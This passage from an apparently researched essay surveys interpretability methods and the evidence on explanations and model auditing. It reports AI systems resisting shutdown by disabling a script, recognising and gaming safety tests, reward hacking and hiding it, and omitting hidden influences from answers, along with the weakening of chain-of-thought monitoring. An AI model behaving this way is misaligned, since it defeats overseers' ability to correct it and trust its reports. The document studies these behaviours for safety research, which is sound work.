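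Current methods are far from complete. According to Barez and colleagues, a typical circuit explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. The rest may be unimportant, or it may include what the model does in the rare cases that worry safety researchers. Most methods explain how a model chose a single token, while a deceptive plan could unfold over thousands. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. Amodei says the company had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model but believed that even a small one may contain a billion concepts.

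Barez and colleagues regard these as open problems rather than fundamental barriers. Supporters of the ambitious programme propose starting with lenient measures of how well a circuit explains a behaviour and making them stricter as methods improve. Training models to have simpler internal structure may also help, though nobody yet knows whether this can lead to complete understanding.

A correct account of the mechanism would not by itself make a model safe, either. Developers may edit the right component and find that other components compensate, or that the edit has no effect in a different setting. The University of Oxford's announcement of the survey stresses that understanding how models work is not on its own a solution to AI safety.

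The view is most convincing as an account of what a guarantee would require. If the mechanism is to guarantee safety on untested inputs, the account of it must rule out any unknown part changing the result, and no one can yet give such an account of a leading model. Taken strictly, the view implies that developers should not claim guarantees for these models. Amodei avoids this conclusion by saying that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance makes problems easier to find. This position is reasonable, but it drops the requirement for a complete account of the mechanism and needs a separate argument for how much partial evidence is enough.

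## The view that partial evidence from inside the model is enough

Some interpretability researchers think partial evidence is enough if it helps with a defined task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this view in December 2025, when Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. The team now chooses a safety goal, such as catching deception in future models, and looks for a "proxy task" that researchers can test on today's models to track progress towards that goal. It then tries the simplest methods first.

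Their main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that correlated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, a technique known as steering, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

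The researchers only needed to know how to weaken the model's recognition of tests, not how that recognition worked. Nanda and colleagues note that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could itself have caused the misbehaviour. They doubt this happened but recommend checking for it. The 8% is therefore a good reason to distrust the 0%, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often the model would misbehave in use.

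### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

The team changed direction partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The standard version approximates the activations *h* by

*ĥ* = *b* + Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where each *d*ᵢ is a direction in the dictionary and *b* is a constant. Training minimises

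|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ Σ |*a*ᵢ|.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the *a*ᵢ to zero. Researchers then look at the texts for which a particular *a*ᵢ is large and label that item, for example as "Texas".

The team improved the reconstruction but learned little about whether the dictionaries were useful. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody expected one or knew how small the error had to be before people could rely on the labels.

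Practical tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a probe restricted to a few dictionary items would work better on new kinds of data than an ordinary probe on the raw activations, because people could read what it relied on. This prediction was mostly wrong. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). Nanda and colleagues cite one study in which sparse autoencoders were better at detecting personal information, though they did worse on the English data. They also did not beat simple steering in the work on Sonnet 4.5. Nanda (2025) used this comparison to explain the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

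These results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect something a researcher has already defined. They are better at finding things researchers weren't looking for. Nanda and colleagues credit them with showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with extracting a hidden goal. The team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoder research because it thought the field was investing too much in it.

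Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks contain some readable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Partial methods would then succeed because they deal with the readable structure, but the hidden fault that supporters of ambitious interpretability worry about might lie in the messy part. The team is willing either to ignore that part or to put limits on its effect. Only limits would reassure someone who worries about unknown mechanisms, and researchers have made little progress on the messy part.

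Sometimes the simplest method does not involve looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before the end. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's chain of thought suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. The researchers tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so confusion may explain Gemini's behaviour but not theirs.

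### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is working on ways to monitor misalignment that isn't stated in a model's output, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its root cause. It also does basic research on how models think and generalise.

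One of Lindsey's reasons is that models already misbehave in ways developers need to investigate, including by attacking real computer systems. Another is that outputs and written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

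This second reason complicates DeepMind's advice to start with the chain of thought, which worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the confusion was obvious in the text. It also makes internal evidence more necessary but no more reliable. Neither team's decision shows that complete understanding is impossible. Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency, and Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with enough time and investment.

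Newer tools are often designed to read what a model represents instead of tracing a whole computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such tool, which reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers. The original averages many measurements of how small changes in a layer's activations affect later results, and some of these measurements are very noisy. The new version groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, it more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though a list of concepts doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next.

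### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May 2026, produce paragraphs of ordinary English. They use three copies of the model under study:

1. The target model, which stays unchanged, reads some text. The researchers record its activations *h* for one token at one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network.
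2. The verbaliser receives *h* in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation *z*.
3. The reconstructor reads only *z* and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the activations.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error |*h* − *ĥ*|², and rewards the verbaliser for explanations that lead to a small error.

In some early runs, the verbaliser's text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train the verbaliser and the reconstructor on another Claude model's summaries of the text that the target model was reading.

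They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. It is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average.

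A good reconstruction shows that the explanation carries information about the activations, but not that the explanation is true. If the verbaliser described every text about tax as being about whales, and every text about whales as being about tax, a reconstructor trained with it would learn the swap. The reconstruction could then be excellent even though every explanation was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes reduced the score only slightly, which is evidence against a code in the exact wording. The test would not detect the swap of whales and tax, because translation would preserve it.

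For *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), researchers in the MATS programme trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's ordinary descriptions of texts, and the other from descriptions that Claude had tried to make entirely false. Their final reconstruction scores were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. But when another Claude model checked the explanations against the texts, it rated only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims as true, and 0.7% of the second's. The first figure had fallen from 21% during training.

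A few correct details may be enough for a good score. Even Claude's false descriptions almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of the ordinary descriptions, which is about that word, scored 0.67. Training does remove claims that don't help the reconstructor. When the researchers ended every starting description with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the verbaliser stopped repeating it within the first 12% of the main training. The demand was always the same, so it took up space without helping. A false claim that varies with the text can help the reconstructor and therefore survive training.

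The MATS researchers used a small model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used for the same model. They report that Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 does much better than theirs, and that the text supports 64% of its claims about themes, 28% about named people or things, and 24% about details. Its reconstruction score was lower than theirs, at 0.61, which is further evidence that the score does not measure whether the claims are true.

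### Checking the text by other methods

A reader can check a claim about the input by looking at the input, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way, such as the claim that it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the explanations to generate hypotheses, then look for other evidence. They give more weight to broad themes and to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because among claims about the input, these kinds were more often true.

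In one check, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" by ending the second line with "rabbit". The explanation for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed the explanation to be about a mouse and cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

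The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model accordingly, odd answers became much more common. A random change to the activations had less effect. This is good evidence that the explanation captured something that influenced the answer. A stricter control, similar to Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels, would be to edit an unrelated claim in the same explanation.

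The researchers also compared the explanations with other sources of evidence. In one test, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. Tracing the influence of features on the output, much as in the addition study, supported this interpretation.

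In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The explanations referred to the language of the reply long before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. This case supports the pragmatic view well because the explanations only had to suggest where to look.

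It is harder to check whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect recognition and measured how often the explanations referred to a test. Such references were more common in tests than in real use. They also became more common when the researchers steered the model towards recognising tests, and less common when the researchers steered it away. More realistic prompts tended to reduce them, although several of these differences were within the noise. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such references for 26% of the problems in a popular coding test and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These figures are useful for comparing situations, but they don't measure how often the model recognises a test, because the researchers counted a transcript if the explanation of any one of 50 sampled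 tokens referred to a test.

### Whether success on a proxy task carries over

A method may do well on a proxy task but fail at the real one. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

In Anthropic's auditing test of natural language autoencoders, the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. The training gave it odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to discover what connected these habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability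 tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

But the researchers had trained the autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for these scoring flaws. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned particular habits but not the connection between them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

A method that succeeds 15% of the time is useful if it produces leads that people can check, but its failure to find a problem is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and an audit finds the goal in 15% of such models and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to about 8.6% (0.085/0.985).

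Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes that detect the signal while the model runs. A monitor can work whether or not the signal causes the cheating, as long as the two keep occurring together. Someone who knew the mechanism could better predict whether they still will after further training.

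Nanda and colleagues accept that proxy tasks can mislead. They advise researchers to keep asking how a task might diverge from the real goal, test their methods on different data, and replace a task that no longer tracks the goal. They add that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by requiring researchers to predict the effect of an intervention. In their experience, research goes wrong more easily without proxy tasks. For example, they spent months improving reconstruction scores without learning whether sparse autoencoders were useful.

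This reply is convincing as advice about research but less convincing as a reason to rely on a model. Testing on different data helps only if the data include the conditions that change the model's behavior, such as the year in the prompt for the model trained to write insecure code.

A better argument for using internal evidence when deciding whether to rely on a model is that it can add to other evidence. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* recommends interpretability as one part of a portfolio of safeguards, and warns that errors in current tools prevent very confident conclusions. How much internal evidence adds depends on whether the safeguards fail in the same cases. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 50%. If the failures are independent, only 10% of dangerous models pass both. If the internal check misses every model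 that the tests miss, 20% pass both, the same as with the tests alone.

### The case for continuing with full reverse engineering

Supporters of full reverse engineering want to know whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests testing this with causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations wherever their explanation implies that the replacement should make no difference, then check whether the model performs as well as before. The essay concedes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures supporters can devise, so the programme starts with more lenient ones. Those scores alone don't settle whether the programme will succeed. Steady progress on the intermediate measures would be a reason to continue, and a long period without any would support DeepMind's decision.

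*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that proxy tasks push understanding aside. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but the results are judged against less demanding methods that look only at inputs and outputs. Research therefore survives if it beats those methods, whether or not it explains anything. The essay says natural language autoencoders fail both as explanations and as tools, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and the verbaliser may invent the thoughts that a monitor is looking for. The criticism of them as explanations is fair, but they have been more useful as tools than the essay suggests, because they helped researchers find the faulty training data.

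A commenter on the DeepMind post objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The commenter argued that major discoveries often come from curiosity, and that researchers who must show results on a task within weeks may never make them. Nanda and colleagues think this might be true, and want part of the field to keep doing research out of curiosity. They regard full reverse engineering as one bet among many, and say they would welcome a highly complex method if it demonstrably worked.

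On this view, making advanced AI go well does not require near-complete understanding. The examples given for the view support it when the task is to find and fix a particular problem, since researchers can do that with a partial account and then check the result. None of the examples covers the different task of showing that no other problem remains.

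## Whether explanations make people's confidence more accurate

People who favor giving users explanations expect them to help users judge when to rely on a model. Researchers test this by asking people to make decisions using a model's advice, with or without an explanation. A helpful explanation should lead people to accept more of the model's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, whereas one that only increases trust will lead them to accept more of both.

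An overall score for how well people use a model's advice can rise simply because they accept more of it. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases, and people accept 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They then accept a right answer or reject a wrong one 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6). If explanations raise both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, the score rises to 74%, although people have become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

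### Three large experiments

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but the models in those studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model alone 87.0%, and people with the model's help 74.6%. Anything that made people defer to the model would have made their decisions more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore used models about as accurate as people.

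The study recruited 1,626 crowd workers, some of whom failed the screening, to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Each condition had about 100 people. Some saw only the model's answer and the probability it gave that answer. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

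People judged beer reviews correctly 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the model's answer and probability, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations written by a person did no better than LIME's, so poor explanations are unlikely to fully account for the lack of improvement.

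*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 crowd workers estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw the formula behind them, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. The model used two facts about each apartment for some people and eight for others.

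People who saw the two-fact model's formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model without seeing its formula. The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. People who could see a formula corrected this error less than people who could not, and the result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

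Shah, in the Stanford HAI article, attributes this result to a false sense of trust. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment, and their evidence favours this explanation. In the fourth experiment, the groups no longer differed significantly when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula also did not make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, which it should have done if it had increased their trust.

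Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants real cases of acute respiratory failure, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Without AI help, they diagnosed about 73% correctly. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when a heat map showed which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

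The researchers also trained some models to be biased, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not help them recover, even when the maps highlighted something irrelevant such as low bone density. This is strong evidence against relying on clinicians to notice a bad model, because the heat maps did point to the fault. The students in the wolf experiment could recognise snow at a glance, but a clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to work out that the model may be estimating the patient's age.

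Other medical results are less informative. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, then to 88.5% with saliency maps, but the second gain was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the participants received only correct advice, so the explanations might have helped by making them more willing to accept any advice.

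### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain a prediction in fluent prose, which might be easier to use than a heat map or a formula. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered study of 320 people, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. GPT-4o predicted whether students would pass a class or whether people earned more than a certain amount, and was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Participants saw the prediction alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

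People followed the predictions significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with no explanation, but no style of explanation had a detectable effect on accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. Marusich and colleagues had expected the most persuasive explanations to have the largest effect on reliance, but the effect of these explanations seemed weaker. Only 80 people saw each style, so a small effect on accuracy could have gone undetected.

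In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the proportion of appropriate responses to advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people accepted advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell them apart. The gain may resemble the one in the example above, from 68% to 74%.

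In another experiment, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. They became more certain of their answers over the three stages. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would have done better by accepting its answers.

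These trials are consistent with earlier work. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis which found that explanations based on rules or important inputs often have no benefit over showing the prediction alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and also list explanations by example and by important inputs as having no effect on appropriate reliance. They report better results for cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them wait for the explanation. But in at least one experiment, cognitive forcing also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers.

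### The cost of checking an answer

One proposed reason for these failures is that people treat any explanation as a sign of competence. Bansal and colleagues note that psychologists have found the same with human explanations, which can persuade listeners even when wrong. This would explain why explanations often increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The apartment experiments suggest a second reason, that an explanation can distract people from the case itself.

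In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one, and that most explanations do not make checking much easier. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI chose the exit of a maze and was wrong a fifth of the time. Some people also saw an explanation, which highlighted the AI's supposed route through the maze.

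The highlighted route made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. In 50 × 50 mazes, which are slow to solve but quick to check when a route is shown, it led people to accept fewer wrong exits and answer more accurately. Written directions, such as "left, left, up", did not help because they took too much effort to follow. They did not increase reliance either, which is evidence against the idea that people treat any explanation as a sign of competence. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

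*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) extends this idea to decisions in general, arguing that explanations help to the extent that they let people verify the answer. For example, people can verify where Einstein was born if the explanation is a passage from a trusted source that names his birthplace. Highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the review is positive, since the critic may go on to condemn the film. No explanation lets a judge verify that a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome is still in the future.

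Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and ask whether people with the AI did better than either could alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They did in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people with the AI also outperformed both without explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known. One of the five, a trivia experiment, is also doubtful because Bansal and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it as one where the AI alone did better than people using it.

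A route through a maze, like Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted words, can help people even if it isn't faithful, because they can check the route whether or not the AI used it to choose the exit. A faithful list of the inputs behind a prediction may still give people no way to tell whether the prediction is right.

### How to measure appropriate reliance

Researchers disagree about what counts as relying on a model appropriately, though most start from the idea that people should accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies they examined compared only the advice and the final decision with the correct answer. By this measure, a person who ignored the advice but happened to agree with it would count as having relied on it.

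Another ten studies avoided this by asking people for their own answer first. They then measured how often people switched from a wrong answer to right advice, and how often they kept a right answer when the advice was wrong. The last two studies classified the AI's influence on each decision as beneficial or harmful. But asking for an answer first can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people price every apartment before seeing the model, the harm from showing the formula disappeared.

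All these measures judge people by how a case turned out, which can depend on luck. Fok imagines two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so accepting the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, similarly argues on a statistics blog that a person who correctly judges that the AI is more likely to be right, and follows it, has not relied on it too much just because it turns out to be wrong. Fok would instead judge people by whether they followed whoever was more likely to be right, given what they knew.

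Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, whose authors include Hullman, separate two mistakes. People can follow the AI too often or too seldom, or they can follow it in the wrong cases. Let *R* be the best expected score anyone could get by choosing between their own answer and the AI's in each case, and *B* the score people actually get. Let *R*ᵐ be the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as they do when the two answers differ. The losses are

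reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ)/Δ and discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*)/Δ,

where Δ is how far *R* exceeds the score from always following the AI or always ignoring it, whichever is better.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 60, and a perfect judge could tell which. The judge would score 100, which is *R*. Always following the AI would score 60, so Δ is 40. If the person follows the AI on 70 questions, the best possible score is 90. But if only 45 of those 70 answers are right, the person scores 60, with the other 15 correct answers coming from the 30 questions where they kept their own answer. The reliance loss is 10/40, or 25%, and the discrimination loss is 30/40, or 75%, so telling this person to trust the AI less would address only the reliance loss.

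Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in Bansal's data on the logic questions. People followed the AI too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The main analysis probably overstates how well anyone could have chosen, because it assumes that people could know the right choice in each case, but the conclusion held under a more cautious estimate. The result suggests that people need help recognising the cases where a model tends to fail, which a general warning about its accuracy does not provide.

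### Auditors and developers

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies tested laypeople or crowd workers. Even the experiments with clinicians tested people who use a model's advice on individual cases. Auditors and developers instead decide whether a model is good enough to use at all. They can take longer, compare many cases and change the inputs to see what happens. Fok explicitly excludes debugging and auditing from the argument, and accepts that faithful explanations may be useful there.

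Guo's framework also fits auditors poorly. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who already knows how likely the AI is to be right in each kind of case. This decision-maker would learn nothing new from an explanation computed from the case and the AI's answer. An auditor doesn't have this knowledge and may want an explanation to get it.

Some evidence suggests that explanations help people judge whole models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their model's formula to design apartments it would misprice, and say this would have been harder with a black box. Crowd workers also used LIME to choose between two classifiers of online posts. But Bansal and colleagues cite a study in which explanations misled data scientists into trusting models too much when deciding whether to deploy them, so technical training does not remove the problem.

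A direct test would measure how many sound and how many faulty models auditors approved, with and without explanations. Anthropic's auditing test of natural language autoencoders came close, but it used a single faulty model and the auditor was an AI agent.

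## Whether experiments on a network identify one mechanism

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested each spot separately without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 10,000 spots of pure noise gives about 500 false positives.

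*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It defines a "dead salmon" as an explanation that a method produces for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, such as a network whose parameters are still random. Adebayo and colleagues found such explanations among saliency maps, and other researchers have since got them from probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction. The last two methods intervene on a network's internal parts, so intervening does not by itself prevent the problem.

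The paper proposes a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* copies with random parameters, then scores every explanation in the same way. If *k* of the random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a version of the test that takes little compute can reach the 5% threshold.

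When the paper applied this test to probes, some apparent findings disappeared. Probes could predict whether a film review was positive from every layer of BERT, an older language model, much better than chance. But they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random copies. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

A third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the representations in Pythia-160M, a small model. The probe explained about 45% of the variation using the model's initial representations of the place names, before any layer had processed them, and about 38% after random layers had processed them. Trained layers gave better results than random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network.

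A probe that fails this test may still be detecting real information, because much of what it uses is already in the input words, and layers with random weights pass a lot of it on. Comparing against random layers separates what the network computes from what was already in its input, which comparing against guessing cannot do.

Beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. Two incompatible explanations of a trained network might both pass it. Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence rules out all but one explanation, or all but a set of equivalent ones.

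### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a small network pass the field's usual tests. They trained the network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, the same task as networks A and B above. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

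A circuit passed if it gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits did. Méloux and colleagues then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, which can often be done in more than one way. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its activation is their sum. The neuron computes "or" if activations of 1 and 2 both count as "on", but it computes "and" if only 2 does.

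An interpretation passed if calculating its later gates from the earlier ones gave the same results as reading them from the neurons. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, and there were 45,543 in total.

They also started with algorithms and used causal abstraction to search for neurons that matched them. They tried only two algorithms on this network. Both got perfect scores, and they matched the network in 159 different ways in total. A perfect score therefore didn't establish which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

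The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to about 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. When the search started from algorithms, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity.

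These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. Running a circuit alone is also a weak test of whether the intact network works that way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which better experiments can determine which mechanism the network uses. A network copies its input *X* into two hidden units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The circuit containing only *A*, the circuit containing only *B* and the circuit containing both all give the right answers when run alone. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the circuits containing only *A* and only *B* are the same size.

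If *X* is 0 and a researcher sets *A* to 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit containing only *B* predicts 0, so this experiment rules it out. Setting *B* to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only *A* in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both.

More varied interventions can rule out more explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. With a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which intervention will distinguish between the explanations. Interventions also don't guarantee a single answer, since all 159 matches in Méloux's network had already passed tests that swapped activations between inputs.

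These are all toy networks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a somewhat larger one to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may be different, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why. That seems fair, because researchers can't check a language model by listing all its circuits.

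### Matching any network to any algorithm

In causal abstraction, the simplest map from a network to an algorithm assigns each of the algorithm's variables to certain neurons. A linear map can use weighted sums of neurons, and a non-linear map can combine them in more complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task.

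The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. It also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Sutter and colleagues argue that language models come close to meeting these conditions.

The theorem holds because the map is unrestricted. No two inputs share the same activations, so the map can recover the entire input from them. It can then relabel the activations so that every swap produces the output the algorithm predicts. The map therefore performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

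They showed that such maps can be learned in practice, using sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. With non-linear maps, it matched language models with random parameters on 100% of tests, although those models cannot do the task. It also matched small trained models that had never learned the task, though less often.

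Requiring a linear map makes the claim testable again. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues studied, linear maps came close to a perfect match only by the end of training, and their scores rose roughly as the model improved at the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Other researchers have found concepts that seem to be stored non-linearly, and a linear search could miss them. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

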